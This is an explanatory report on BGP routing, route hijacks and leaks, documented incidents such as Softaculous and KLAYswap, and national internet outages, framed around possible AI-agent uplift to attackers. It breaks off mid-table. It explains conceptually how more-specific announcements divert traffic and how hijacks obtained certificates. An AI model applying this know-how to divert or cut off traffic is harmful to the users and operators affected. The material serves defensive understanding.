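# How much AI agents could help attacks on internet routing and national connectivity

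## How does internet routing work, and what does it mean for a country to lose connectivity?

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that carry one another's traffic. Routing is the process that determines where each network sends each piece of data. A country is online only while the networks its residents use have routes to the rest of the world, and the rest of the world has routes back. Mistakes, cut cables, power failures and government orders have all broken that connection. A newer worry is that AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could make it easier for someone to break it on purpose. How much they could help depends on where the connection can fail and how hard each kind of failure already is to cause.

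### Networks, addresses and announcements

Engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system (AS). An AS is a network, or a group of networks, that operates under one routing policy and has its own identifying number. A mobile operator might be one AS and a university another. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) explains that an AS can be complicated inside but appears to other networks to have a single coherent routing plan. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 visible autonomous systems in January 2026. Some 66,500 of them carried only their own traffic, and the other 11,400 also carried traffic for other networks.

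Every device on the internet needs an address. Networks announce about 3.1 billion addresses under IPv4, the older of the two address systems in use. Routers, the machines that forward data between networks, could not hold a separate entry for each address, so networks announce them in blocks called prefixes. At the end of 2025, the IPv4 routing table held about 1,050,000 prefixes, and 84% of them were small blocks of 256, 512 or 1,024 addresses.

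Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which prefixes they can reach. Suppose a university announces its prefix to the operator that connects it. The operator's router compares the new route with any others it has for the same prefix. If the new one is best, the router stores it and announces the prefix to its neighbours, adding the operator's number to the list of networks along the path. The neighbours do the same, and the route spreads outward one network at a time. Data for the university then travels along the path in the opposite direction.

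BGP routers send these updates only when something changes, with no periodic refresh. According to APNIC, an overloaded router that drops an update may therefore keep announcing a "ghost" route to a destination that is no longer reachable. There is also no master copy of the routing table. Across the 1,026 vantage points in APNIC's long-run data, the number of visible prefixes varied by around 50,000. An outage can therefore look complete from one place and partial from another.

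### Who carries whose traffic

The routes a network passes on depend on its contracts with other networks. In a transit contract, one network pays another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. In peering, two networks exchange only their own traffic and that of their customers, according to WIK's *Competitive conditions on transit and peering markets*. A few very large networks, known as Tier 1, reach the entire internet through unpaid peering and buy no transit, according to BEREC (2024), the body of European telecom regulators.

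NIST's *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes an unwritten rule about announcements that comes with these arrangements. A network announces every route it has to its customers, but announces only its own prefixes and those of its customers to its peers and transit providers. The reason is commercial, since a small company that pays two providers doesn't want to carry traffic between them, and its links couldn't handle that traffic anyway.

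Many networks peer at an internet exchange point (IXP), a site where they connect and swap traffic directly. Without one, a message between two networks in the same city may leave the country on an expensive international link and come back on another. The Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* counts 31 countries and territories that have large population centres and no reported exchange. When undersea cables failed off East Africa in mid-2024, service in Kenya and South Africa stayed fairly stable. Polk (2024), in *Introducing the Pulse IXP Tracker*, credits their exchanges and additional cables. Polk works for the Internet Society, which promotes exchanges, and it is impossible to tell from one episode how much the exchanges helped and how much the additional cables did. Still, an exchange can keep traffic between a country's own networks flowing when international cables fail, because that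 traffic doesn't need to leave the country.

### Why the smaller block wins

Suppose a network called Alder holds 1,024 addresses and announces them as one prefix, or block of addresses. Birch, a network on another continent, announces a prefix of 256 addresses that lies inside Alder's block. A router that receives both announcements will use Birch's for any address in the smaller block. The first rule of route advertisement in *CIDR Address Strategy* (Fuller and Li, 2006) is that forwarding follows the longest match, meaning the matching entry that specifies the destination most narrowly. Similarly, a postal depot with instructions to put Elm Street mail on one van and mail for 12 Elm Street on another would put a letter for number 12 on the second van.

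Even a router next to Alder will send traffic for those 256 addresses to Birch if it has accepted Birch's route. Traffic for the remaining 768 addresses still goes to Alder. If Birch had announced the full block of 1,024 instead, the two entries would have matched equally well, and routers would have chosen between them by other criteria, such as the length of the path. NIST explains that networks closer to Birch would then send their traffic to Birch, while the others would keep sending theirs to Alder.

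The rule has legitimate uses. For example, Birch might rent 256 addresses from Alder and buy a second connection from another network. Birch would then need its own route so that others could reach it through the second connection. Operators also announce smaller blocks to steer traffic over particular links. More than half of the entries in APNIC's table (544,000) were more specific than another entry that covered the same addresses, so getting rid of the rule would disrupt a great deal of legitimate routing.

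But Birch's announcement contains the same prefix and path whether Birch rents the addresses or has no connection with Alder, so other networks cannot tell from the message which is true. *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Murphy, 2006) points out that BGP has no mechanism to check that an AS has the authority to announce a prefix, and NIST lists the same gap nearly two decades later. Neighbouring routers can share a secret that proves a message came from the neighbour, which stops outsiders from inserting messages. This does not stop a genuine neighbour from sending a false route, whether through error, malice or because an intruder controls it.

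BGP doesn't record who holds an address block or which networks the holder has authorised to announce it. That information sits in registries outside the protocol. Two add-ons make some of it available to operators that choose to check. RPKI is a public-key system in which address holders state which networks may announce their prefixes, and ASPA is a signed record of a network's transit providers. People do the rest of the checking. Senki's *Can Nation-State BGP Hijack Parts of the Internet?*, an essay written from the operators' side, describes how engineers pool routing data in public archives, phone one another when a strange route appears, and filter or disconnect a network that keeps causing trouble. It argues that an attack on routing is hard to hide and that operators can undo it. Both points are fair, but all of this happens after traffic has already been misdirected.

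### Hijacks, leaks and withdrawals

If Birch had no right to those 256 addresses, its announcement was a route hijack, in which a network announces a prefix, or a path to it, without the right to do so. The effect on visitors to a website in the block depends on what Birch does with the traffic. If Birch discards it, the site stops loading for some visitors and works normally for others, while the rest of the internet seems fine. If Birch runs an imposter site, visitors may see a convincing login page, perhaps with a browser warning about its certificate. If Birch reads the traffic and passes it on, they may notice only a slight delay, or nothing. Someone whose home connection uses one of the hijacked addresses can still send requests, but many of the replies go to Birch, so most of the internet appears to be down.

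A route leak occurs when a network passes on a genuine route to another network that should not have received it. Most leaks are accidents. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) describes a common case in which a customer with two transit providers learns a route from one and announces it to the other. The second provider often accepts the route, because operators tend to prefer routes through their customers over routes through their peers. Traffic between two large networks then passes through a small one. The traffic may still arrive by this detour, but if there is too much of it, the small network drops most of it, and many unrelated services slow down or stop responding for users at the same moment.

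A withdrawal is the removal of a route. A network can send an explicit notice that it no longer reaches a prefix, or replace the old route with a new one. It can also close the connection with its neighbour, which cancels every route the two had exchanged, as Rekhter and colleagues set out. Each router that loses its best route looks for another among those its neighbours have offered. If it finds one, users see a short stall at most. If no route remains anywhere, the addresses can't be reached from the rest of the internet, and the people using them can't reach anything outside their own network. In an outage on February 20, 2026 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, some customers who had brought their own addresses lost their routes this way.

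The difference between a hijack and a withdrawal matters a good deal for national outages. A hijack contains a false claim that somebody can check against a registry, which a withdrawal does not. A network is entitled to stop announcing its own prefixes, so other networks have no grounds to refuse the withdrawal, and they usually have no other way to reach the addresses.

### What a country's connection rests on

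Connectivity depends on other layers besides routing, including the management plane, which is the set of systems and accounts an operator uses to control its network equipment. Engineers use it to change routes, install software and restart machines. An intruder with the same access could issue commands that the equipment would accept as legitimate, so a compromise of the management plane can cause failures in any other part of the network.

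The domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into addresses. When it fails, browsers cannot find where to send their requests, even if every route and cable is working. To most people, this looks the same as a lost connection. A recent case in Germany was caused by faulty DNSSEC signatures, the cryptographic signatures that let a computer check a name record. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference*, a review of the second quarter of 2026, includes this case alongside a cable cut in Saint Lucia and the end of an 88-day blackout in Iran.

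Cables and electricity are the bottom layer. Another of Cloudflare's quarterly reviews attributes one outage to a stray bullet that hit a cable and others to a power failure caused by a rogue contractor. It also lists outages from an earthquake, a fire, a targeted cyberattack and government-ordered shutdowns during school exams. These reviews include only a selection of confirmed events, so they can't show the true share of each cause, but they do show that many outages begin outside BGP.

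Physical failures also show up in routing data. When a building loses power, its routers shut down and neighbouring routers drop the routes through them. On July 7, 2025, a fire at a telecommunications hub in Cairo killed four people, and APNIC's records show an anomaly in the prefixes of four Egyptian networks that began the same day. Someone who looked only at the routing table would see that prefixes were missing but could not tell whether the cause was a fire, a mistyped instruction or an attack.

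Networks that look separate at one layer may share a dependency at another. For example, two competing operators may use the same cable, power supply or make of router. Common-cause failures, in which one shared problem disables several supposedly independent systems, are the main reason that a count of operators overstates how well a country is protected. Networks also differ in how they cross national borders, which makes a country's protection harder to assess. Senki notes that some autonomous systems span many countries, while others have no more than two links to a local provider. It also notes that satellite links kept working when Egypt disconnected its cables at the landing point.

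### Total loss, partial loss and loss of one operator

Reports of a country "going offline" cover very different events. The most useful facts about each are the share of users who lost service and how long they lost it. In a total loss, nearly all users on every operator (say, nine in ten or more) cannot reach the outside world. In a partial loss, a smaller share loses service across several operators or regions, or most people keep a connection that is too slow to use. The loss of one operator directly cuts off all of its customers, and can also affect smaller networks that buy transit from it and shops and banks whose card terminals depend on it.

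Duration can outweigh the share. The figures below are for an invented country with 10 million internet users.

| Event | Users offline | Duration | User-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 10 million | 1 hour | 10 million |
| Partial loss across several operators | 3 million | 24 hours | 72 million |
| Loss of one operator with 40% of users | 4 million | 12 hours | 48 million |

By this measure the total loss is the mildest of the three, but the measure leaves out whether people have alternatives. When one operator fails, people can borrow a neighbour's phone or switch to a second SIM card, and a hospital can fall back on its other supplier. A total loss removes those options, so an hour of it may do more harm than the arithmetic suggests. How long an outage lasts depends on its cause. Engineers can reverse a bad route within minutes of finding it if they still control their equipment,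 but they can't fix a broken undersea cable until a repair ship reaches it.

The share of users who are offline is usually an estimate. Cloudflare, for example, detects disruptions by comparing the traffic on its own network with the level it would normally expect. A 40% fall in traffic may mean that 40% of users are offline, or that everyone is online but video no longer plays. A country can also lose all its international links while domestic services keep working, provided local networks can exchange traffic with each other and look up domain names without relying on systems abroad. Traffic measured from outside the country will then show a total loss, even though residents can still use some services.

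### AI agents and uplift

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, it might run a program, read the results and decide what to try next. A chatbot that only explains how routing works is not an agent in this sense.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than the same attacker could without it. Without AI, that attacker still has search engines, published research and ready-made software, and can hire other people if they have enough money. If an agent breaks into a test network, that shows what the agent can do, but measuring uplift also requires finding out how far comparable people get in the same test with everything except the agent.

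The same agent can give different attackers different kinds of uplift. A skilled state team that already succeeds in 30 days gains speed if an agent cuts the work to 20, and it may also be able to work on five targets in the time that one used to take. A criminal group's costs might fall because it needs fewer specialists. For a beginner who would otherwise have failed, the agent replaces skill, and even a rise in the chance of success from zero to one in fifty could matter if there are many beginners. All of these gains are small if the agent speeds up a step that wasn't holding the attacker back. If a team spends 25 of the 30 days waiting for someone to hand over a password, an agent that does all the technical work instantly saves only five days.

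People often disrupt internet routing by accident. Sriram and colleagues wrote in 2016 that networks leaked their internal routes several times a week, with hundreds to thousands of prefixes in each incident, usually for a short time. If a passing fault can cause a bad announcement, making one is not the difficult part of an attack, and AI has little to add to it. AI's help would matter more in gaining control of an operator's equipment beforehand, and in keeping users offline once the operator's engineers begin to respond.

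## What have past routing incidents done?

On April 25, 1997, a software bug caused a router in the network AS 7007 to announce a large part of the internet's addresses as its own. Routers elsewhere preferred these false announcements because they were for smaller blocks of addresses than the genuine ones. Traffic from much of the internet flowed to AS 7007, whose equipment could not handle the volume and dropped it. Engineers disconnected the faulty router, but its routes stayed in other networks' routing tables and prolonged the disruption. In *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, Madory (2023), an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, calls it arguably the first major disruption from a routing leak.

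Several national operators later made mistakes on a similar scale. In December 2004, Turk Telecom announced many address blocks that belonged to other networks. China Telecom did much the same in April 2010, and Telecom Malaysia caused a similar disruption in June 2015. According to Madory, each episode lasted less than an hour and the blocks seemed to follow no pattern, as one would expect from an error.

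In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom accidentally made YouTube unreachable for a large part of the internet. The government had ordered operators to block the site because of a video it considered anti-Islamic. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing routes for smaller ranges within YouTube's address space and discarding the traffic that arrived. This would have affected only Pakistan if the company had kept the routes to itself, but it also passed them to its international transit providers, which spread them around the world.

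In June 2019, Allegheny Technologies, a metals manufacturer that bought transit from two providers, mistakenly passed thousands of routes from one of them to the other, Verizon. Many of these routes were for unusually small blocks of addresses, which the first provider's software had created to steer traffic inside its own network. Verizon accepted the routes and they spread, directing a substantial amount of the internet's traffic toward Allegheny's connection. Verizon could have limited the damage by filtering what its customer announced. By other accounts, the YouTube and Verizon disruptions lasted around two hours each, and both ended once a provider stopped passing on the bad routes.

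### Hijacks to steal cryptocurrency

The best-known deliberate hijacks were thefts. Over several months in 2014, someone diverted the traffic of Bitcoin miners in 22 bursts of about 30 seconds each and collected coins that the miners had earned. In April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's domain name servers for about two hours. When people looked up MyEtherWallet, a website for managing cryptocurrency, the attackers answered with the address of an imposter site. Browsers displayed a prominent warning about the site's certificate, but many people clicked past it and entered their login details.

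Estimates of the amount stolen in the 2018 attack differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Madory puts it at $17 million, and Cloudflare's *What is BGP hijacking?* puts it at about $152,000. The gap may exist because the larger figure includes money the attackers already had in their wallet. The attack depended on users ignoring a warning.

Attackers overcame that obstacle in a theft in February 2022. The website of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, loaded code from another company's server. The attackers hijacked that server's address and then asked a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, for a certificate in the server's name. To check that the applicant controlled the server, the authority contacted it over the internet, but the hijack directed this test to the attackers. The authority issued the certificate, and KLAYswap's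 customers then received malicious code with no warning. They lost about $2 million over several hours.

In August 2022, other attackers used a route hijack to redirect funds from Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service hosted by Amazon. They first put false entries in a public routing database, which convinced a transit provider that a small British hosting company was allowed to carry traffic for Amazon's addresses.

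### The hijack of Softaculous

The most thoroughly measured hijack of 2026 targeted Softaculous, a software company that makes tools for web hosting businesses. One of its products, Virtualizor, manages virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one). On the evening of August 28, an unrelated network began announcing a block of 256 addresses that contained the company's update server and billing site. The block belonged to Hetzner, the German hosting company that Softaculous used, and Hetzner normally announced it only as part of a block 256 times larger. Routers prefer the route that covers fewer addresses, so every router that accepted the false route sent traffic for those 256 addresses to the attacker.

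Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, explains how the attacker then got a certificate. The certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, had for years run its tests from different places around the world, which guards against attacks like the one on KLAYswap. If a hijack reaches only some of those places, the results conflict and Let's Encrypt refuses the request. This hijack spread so widely that enough of the tests reached the attacker's server and agreed. With a valid certificate, the attacker could imitate the company's websites without causing a browser warning.

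The attacker used this position to send out a malicious Virtualizor update. Virtualizor did not yet check updates for a cryptographic signature, so any installation that requested one during the attack would have accepted the package. Virtualizor's own account, *Security Incident* (2026), puts the damage at "a handful of servers". The company can't produce a definitive list of affected servers because the attacker's machine answered the update requests, so they never appeared in the company's logs.

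Softaculous measured the hijack's reach with 368 public vantage points, most of them at large transit networks and exchanges. All 368 carried the false route at some point, and about 72% carried it at a typical moment when it was spreading. The incident lasted about 33 hours from start to finish, including an 11-hour gap in the middle. Even in the first wave, which lasted almost 12 hours, the route appeared at more than half of the vantage points in only 26 of the 71 snapshots, which were taken every ten minutes. The route kept appearing and disappearing, and some networks automatically suppress routes that do this. Softaculous cautions that many of the low readings may be undercounts. Averaged over the whole period, about 28% of vantage points carried the false route, which helps to explain why so few servers received the update.

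Hetzner's response also shows how quickly an address holder can reverse a hijack once it acts. Softaculous reported the problem and escalated it repeatedly. Nearly 12 hours after the hijack began, Hetzner announced the same small block itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner withdrew this announcement early in the afternoon. Less than six hours later the false route returned, and it lasted another ten hours until Hetzner announced the block again.

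Madory identifies several measures that could have stopped the attack earlier. Origin validation accepted the route because the route named Hetzner as its origin and Hetzner's signed record allowed blocks that small. With a stricter record, the route would have spread much less and the certificate authority's tests would probably have given conflicting results. Monitoring could also have raised an alarm, since from almost every vantage point a little-known hosting company suddenly appeared to be the only way to reach part of Hetzner's network. Signed updates would have made the diversion far less useful. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian-language news report *Интернет лихорадит* that the developers added signatures after the attack.

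The motive is unclear. On a mailing list for network operators, Hank (2026) pointed out that the attacker had put a lot of time and effort into the attack with no obvious way to make money, since catching a server mid-update was "hit or miss". Control of machines that host other people's websites could be useful later, but nobody has shown that this was the aim.

### The campaign against Chinese carriers

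A longer campaign was already under way when the Softaculous hijack began. BGPKIT, which makes open-source tools for analysing routing data, reconstructed the campaign from public archives of that data in *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026). It found that two networks targeted addresses of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom between June 10 and October 14, 2026.

Until July 7, the two networks falsely announced themselves as the origin of 13 blocks of 256 addresses each, on at least 26 days. The median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes and the longest lasted 138 minutes. None of the blocks had a signed record at the time, so networks that checked origins had nothing to compare the announcements with.

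On July 19 the attackers changed their method. They left the Chinese carrier as the origin and falsely presented their own network as a stop on the way to it. The six blocks that BGPKIT found that day contained about 1.44 million addresses, compared with about 3,300 in the 13 earlier blocks combined. On August 1, a single snapshot contained 1,294 affected prefixes. The number later settled at 225, then fell to 76, where it stayed from September 29 to October 14. Snapshots after that date, through November 6, contained none.

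These numbers describe routes rather than people. Only one vantage point reported the six large blocks on July 19, which doesn't establish that the attackers controlled the traffic of 1.44 million addresses. But BGPKIT describes its figures as minimums. For this part of the campaign, it took only one snapshot a day from one collection point and would have missed anything brief or local.

People in several Chinese provinces tried to visit ordinary websites and ended up on gambling sites, according to an October 20 statement by CNCERT, China's national internet emergency centre, reproduced in 凤凰网's *中国多省份用户访问请求异常跳转至博彩网站，调查情况公布* (2026). The attackers had diverted some of the carriers' traffic and altered the domain name answers inside it. They did not need to infect anyone's device, according to CGTN's *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites* (2026). CNCERT traced the changes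 to a network outside China that a US company had registered in April. The attackers had also put false entries in a routing database, as in the Celer Bridge case.

CNCERT called the harm serious and widespread but gave no figures for users, provinces or money lost. It published its statement more than four months after the first false routes appeared. CNCERT asked operators to reject routes through the offending network, but the routes had disappeared from BGPKIT's snapshots six days earlier, so something else must have ended them. Neither account describes a carrier losing its connection. The attackers wanted people to visit gambling sites, so they needed them to stay online.

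### How many incidents are there?

Curator, a company that sells protection against online attacks, counted 11 global route leaks and one global hijack in the third quarter of 2026. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that Curator considers this total abnormally high. Other published counts of hijacks are thousands of times larger.

In August 2026, the US House Select Committee on the CCP published *Stranger Pings Chinese Telecom Companies Infiltrate US Infrastructure*, which argues for removing Chinese operators from American networks. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*, the report counted 108,891 hijack events over seven years, or about 40 a day, in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong announced American addresses without authorisation.

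The routing analysts Sergeyev, Madory and Zmijewski (2022) give an even higher figure in their patent, *Methods and apparatus for finding global routing hijacks*. They write that thousands of "hijacks" occur every day, using quotation marks because almost all of them are benign.

| Source | What it counts as a hijack | Published count | Approximate number per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator, in CNews | Hijacks with global spread | 1 in the third quarter of 2026 | 1 |
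| House committee, in ComplexDiscovery | Unauthorised announcements of US addresses by networks linked to China or Hong Kong | 108,891 from January 2018 to May 2025 | 3,700 |
| Sergeyev and colleagues | Any announcement that looks like a hijack, worldwide | Thousands a day | At least 180,000 |

Much of the gap comes from how each source treats announcements that only look wrong. Addresses can look hijacked to an analyst who doesn't know that they are rented, or that a security firm is announcing them for a customer under attack. The committee described its method as high-confidence, but Antipov (2026) notes in *109 тысяч случаев за семь лет* that some of its cases may have been configuration errors. Such errors are still unauthorised announcements, but they don't belong in a total meant to measure attacks.

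The number of hijacks counted also depends on how widely a route must spread to be included. In May 2026 a member of the North American network operators' mailing list accused a network of hijacking several Chinese carriers. Sun (2026) checked the data and found the routes at only one public collector, with no sign that any transit provider had accepted them. The accused network said a faulty filter had sent its internal routes to that collector and to no real router (Tian, 2026). A count based on that collector would have included a large hijack that diverted no traffic.

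Finally, sources count different units. Curator also tracks how many separate networks it sees hijacking, which fell by 38.2% between the third quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026. The number of networks that leaked routes fell by only 6.4%. Curator credits the drop in hijacking to wider use of signed origin records, which is plausible because those records catch false origins but do little about leaks. However, the campaign against Chinese carriers would add at most two networks to this measure, however many prefixes it affected, so the number of hijacking networks can fall even if the remaining ones carry out more serious attacks. Most of that campaign and all of the Softaculous hijack fell in the quarter for which Curator counted a single global hijack, so that count omits at least one of the year's two most important cases.

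### Were most large incidents accidents?

As far as anyone has shown, the incidents that disrupted large parts of the internet were mistakes, including those involving AS 7007, the three national operators and Verizon. In November 2018, the Nigerian operator MainOne also leaked routes by mistake, sending traffic for major content networks through China, and it confirmed the error soon afterwards. More recently, Madory (2025), in *Beyond Their Intended Scope*, described a leak that affected networks around the world, caused by a company that defends customers against floods of traffic.

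Pakistan's block of YouTube was only partly accidental. The operator meant to divert traffic within the country, but its false routes also spread abroad. The same thing happened when telecom operators in Myanmar in 2021 and in Russia in 2022 tried to block Twitter. Madory adds a similar case from June 2026, when India blocked Telegram.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the usual division between big accidents and small attacks. First, analysts infer intent from the pattern of announcements, and Madory warns that attackers may disguise an attack as an accident. Second, the campaign against Chinese carriers was both deliberate and large, at least by number of prefixes.

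The accidents show that a single bad router could once disrupt much of the internet without anyone's skill or planning. Madory wrote in 2023 that large leaks with false origins had since become less frequent because most large operators automatically filter announcements against lists of authorised origins. An attacker who tried to repeat the 1997 AS 7007 incident today would face these filters, which did not exist then.

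### Were deliberate hijacks narrow?

Most deliberate hijacks have had narrow targets. In 2018 and 2022, thieves targeted individual cryptocurrency services, and the Softaculous attacker diverted 256 addresses. In August 2013, Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, carried out hijacks over six days for a unit of the Italian military police.

But an incident can be narrow in the addresses it covers, the networks it reaches, or the number of people it affects. The Softaculous route covered few addresses but spread almost everywhere, while some routes in the Chinese campaign covered very many addresses and may have reached few networks. In the KLAYswap incident, the victims outnumbered the addresses because one hijacked server delivered code to all of the exchange's customers.

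Some deliberate cases were broader by any of these standards. In 2013 researchers discovered that someone in Belarus had been routing other people's traffic through a point where it could be read. The targets included credit card companies and governments around the world. In January 2024 a large European mobile carrier suffered several hours of disruption, the closest of these cases to an attack on national connectivity. Gunnels, in *BGP Hijacking and How to Guard Against It*, treats this as a hijack, although it started with a stolen and very simple password for the carrier's account at the address registry rather than with a false route.

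Most hijacks were narrow more because of what the attackers wanted than because of what they were able to do. A thief has no reason to divert a whole country's traffic, which would overload the thief's server and alert more engineers. Someone who wanted to cause an outage would not have these concerns and could discard the traffic, as Pakistan Telecom did. None of these attackers appears to have tried to disconnect a country through false routes, so the record gives little direct evidence about how well that would work.

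### Were visible incidents short?

This holds only for incidents that caused obvious disruption. The large leaks of 2004, 2010 and 2015 each ended within an hour. The thefts lasted minutes or hours because the thieves needed only enough time to collect the money.

Several less disruptive hijacks lasted much longer. One began in early November 2026 and was still unresolved on December 4, when Spamhaus, which tracks sources of spam, published *The NTT network that isn't NTT*. Spamhaus found a network that had taken the name of a large Japanese telecom company and was announcing about 150,000 addresses belonging to other organisations. The owners were not using these addresses, so no website went down and no customer complained. Spamhaus found the routes only because it monitors every large block of addresses that appears or reappears in the routing table. On November 12, it alerted one of the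 owners and the networks that carried the routes, but none had replied more than three weeks later.

Accidents can last even longer if the traffic still arrives. For more than two years, China Telecom leaked routes from Verizon's network in the Asia-Pacific region, and some traffic for that network detoured through mainland China, which users would have noticed only as a delay, if at all.

How long an incident lasts therefore depends largely on how soon it harms someone who can complain. Diversions that go unnoticed can continue for months, which makes them useful for spying on other people's traffic. Countries worried about being cut off have less reason to fear a long incident, because an attack that took millions of people offline would be noticed almost immediately. But an incident can continue after it is noticed. Softaculous knew about its hijack and still needed hours to get Hetzner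 to act, and the false route returned after Hetzner withdrew its fix.

### What about incidents nobody detected?

Detection often depends on luck. In July 2025 someone hijacked addresses belonging to LACNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. LACNIC first heard of it from a user whose emails were not arriving. It was late in the evening and the problem looked routine, so staff planned to investigate the next day. They found three hijacks over four days, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. With slightly different timing, no email would have gone missing and the staff might never have looked.

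The investigation showed that the attacker had used forged documents to impersonate a small Indonesian internet provider and persuade a multinational operator to connect the fake customer. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes how the address registries jointly confirmed the fraud, after which the operator cut the connection. LACNIC thought the short, scattered announcements looked like reconnaissance to test how far a suspicious route would spread. If so, other tests have probably gone unnoticed.

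Even careful analysts can miss activity recorded in public archives. BGPKIT at first searched only for false origins and concluded that the Chinese campaign had ended on July 7. It found the much larger activity from July 19 onwards after it changed the search to cover the whole path. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk of Stealthy BGP Hijacking under Incomplete Adoption of Route Origin Validation* that partial use of origin validation can also make some hijacks harder to see. A network that validates origins rejects the false route, so its routing table looks clean, but its traffic may still pass through a neighbour that accepted the route and be diverted there.

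Counting undetected incidents would change the three generalisations in different ways. It would probably lower the share of accidents among all incidents, since attackers try to hide and people who make mistakes do not. It would matter much less for the claim that most large disruptions were accidents, because large disruptions are hard to miss. It could raise or lower the typical duration, because monitoring can miss both a five-minute burst and a quiet two-year detour. Undetected spying could be broadly or narrowly targeted, and there is no good way to estimate which.

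Counting unreported incidents would change the history of national outages very little. A hijack could divert part of a country's traffic for weeks without anyone noticing, but it could not keep most of the population offline in secret. A long national outage caused by false routes would almost certainly have left a public record, even if its cause were disputed.

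## What has taken whole countries offline?

Government orders have taken whole countries offline many times, and so have failures of undersea cables and electricity grids. No false route is known to have done so. Mistakes at a single large operator have cut off around a third of a country's people. On rare occasions, attackers have caused similar outages, the most serious in Ukraine in 2023.

### How monitors detect an outage

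Nobody can directly count the people in a country who have lost their connection, so monitors estimate the number from other signs, such as how many of the country's prefixes other networks can still see. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tracks this count with data from public route collectors. It falls sharply when operators withdraw their routes. For example, Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Flow Grenada, the island's main provider, lost all its traffic and all its announced IPv4 addresses at the same moment.

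But many outages leave the routes in place. During Iran's two national shutdowns of 2026, traffic fell almost to zero while the country's IPv4 announcements stayed fairly constant. Cloudflare concluded that the authorities were filtering traffic rather than withdrawing routes. A monitor that only counted IPv4 prefixes would have shown Iran as online throughout.

Active probing avoids this problem by sending test messages and counting the replies. IODA probes addresses in each country from outside. NetBlocks, a monitoring group based in London, also scans national address space and publishes connectivity as a percentage of its normal level. The European address registry's RIPE Atlas sends tests from inside countries, using more than 10,000 small devices that volunteers have plugged into their own connections.

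Probing has its own gaps. Mobile operators often put thousands of phones behind one shared address, and those phones never answer a test from outside. A router may also reply normally while the people behind it can't load a website. RIPE Atlas devices are most common in Europe and in the homes of people interested in networks, so some countries have very few. A device may also stop responding because of a power cut in the building rather than a broken connection.

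Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public monitoring service, measures how much traffic the company receives from each country. This is closer to what users experience, but it depends on what people want to do online as well as what they can do. Cloudflare noted that traffic in most countries that played in the 2026 World Cup rose and fell with the match schedule. A failure can also increase one kind of traffic. When faulty signatures made many German websites unreachable in May 2026, lookups for German domain names increased because computers kept retrying. Some serious faults barely reduce traffic. A software problem disrupted calls and data for Verizon's mobile customers across the United States for much of January 14, 2026, but Cloudflare saw only a minor drop in the network's traffic.

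These methods can give different results for the same event and all be correct. On November 18, 2026, a fault occurred on the SEA-ME-WE 5 undersea cable, about 11 km off Pakistan's coast, and web traffic in the country fell to as much as 36% below normal. BGPKIT's *What BGP shows during the 2026-11-18 SMW5 cable fault* (2026) replayed that day's routing data for 8,896 Pakistani prefixes. All but two remained visible throughout to at least half of their usual collectors, because the routes still existed but had less capacity. The fault was visible in the number of announcements of routes through one Pakistani transit provider, which rose to 14.4 million that day from a typical 3.8 million, apparently because the provider was steering traffic onto other links.

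None of these measurements identifies the cause of an outage. The Republic of Congo had two severe outages in early 2026. In January, after an incident on an undersea cable, traffic fell 82% below the expected level and took about 63 hours to recover. In March, it fell to near zero for about 60 hours around a presidential election. Cloudflare lists the March outage as a government shutdown because the authorities had also shut down the internet around the 2016 and 2021 elections, although they gave no explanation this time. Tanzania's shutdown in October 2025 and its power cut in June 2026 also looked nearly identical in the data.

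### How common is each cause?

The most recent count, Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026), covers July to September. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* that governments ordered 19 of the 49 disruptions, power failures caused 14 and natural disasters caused five. The other 11 include cable cuts and technical faults. The count includes outages limited to one region or network as well as national ones.

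Government shutdowns are the most common cause largely because of Iraq, which turned off the internet 18 times, for 15 to 90 minutes each time, to prevent cheating in national exams. If the Iraqi series counts as one event, the total drops to 32 and power failures become the most common cause by a wide margin. The mix of causes also varies through the year. Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* reports no government shutdowns in the first quarter of 2025 and shutdowns in five countries in the second.

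A count of events gives a 15-minute shutdown the same weight as one that lasts for months. The 18 Iraqi shutdowns lasted at most 27 hours in total. Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted 88 days, nearly 80 times as long, but would add only one to a quarterly count.

Cyberattacks account for few of the recorded outages. The only likely case in Lagonsin's summary is an outage at the Portuguese operator MEO, which followed a reported "mass attack". Some unexplained outages may also have been attacks. In early 2026, for example, Orange Guinée and the British provider TalkTalk both had outages and never published a root cause. Even if every unexplained outage were an attack, power cuts and government orders would still be far more common causes.

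The table below compares some of the best-documented outages. For Rogers, Optus and Kyivstar, the share of users is the number of customers divided by the national population. This is a rough estimate because some customers are businesses and some people have two SIM cards.

| Event | Cause | Users affected | Duration | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Government order | Nearly all | About 5 days | Operators announced their routes again |
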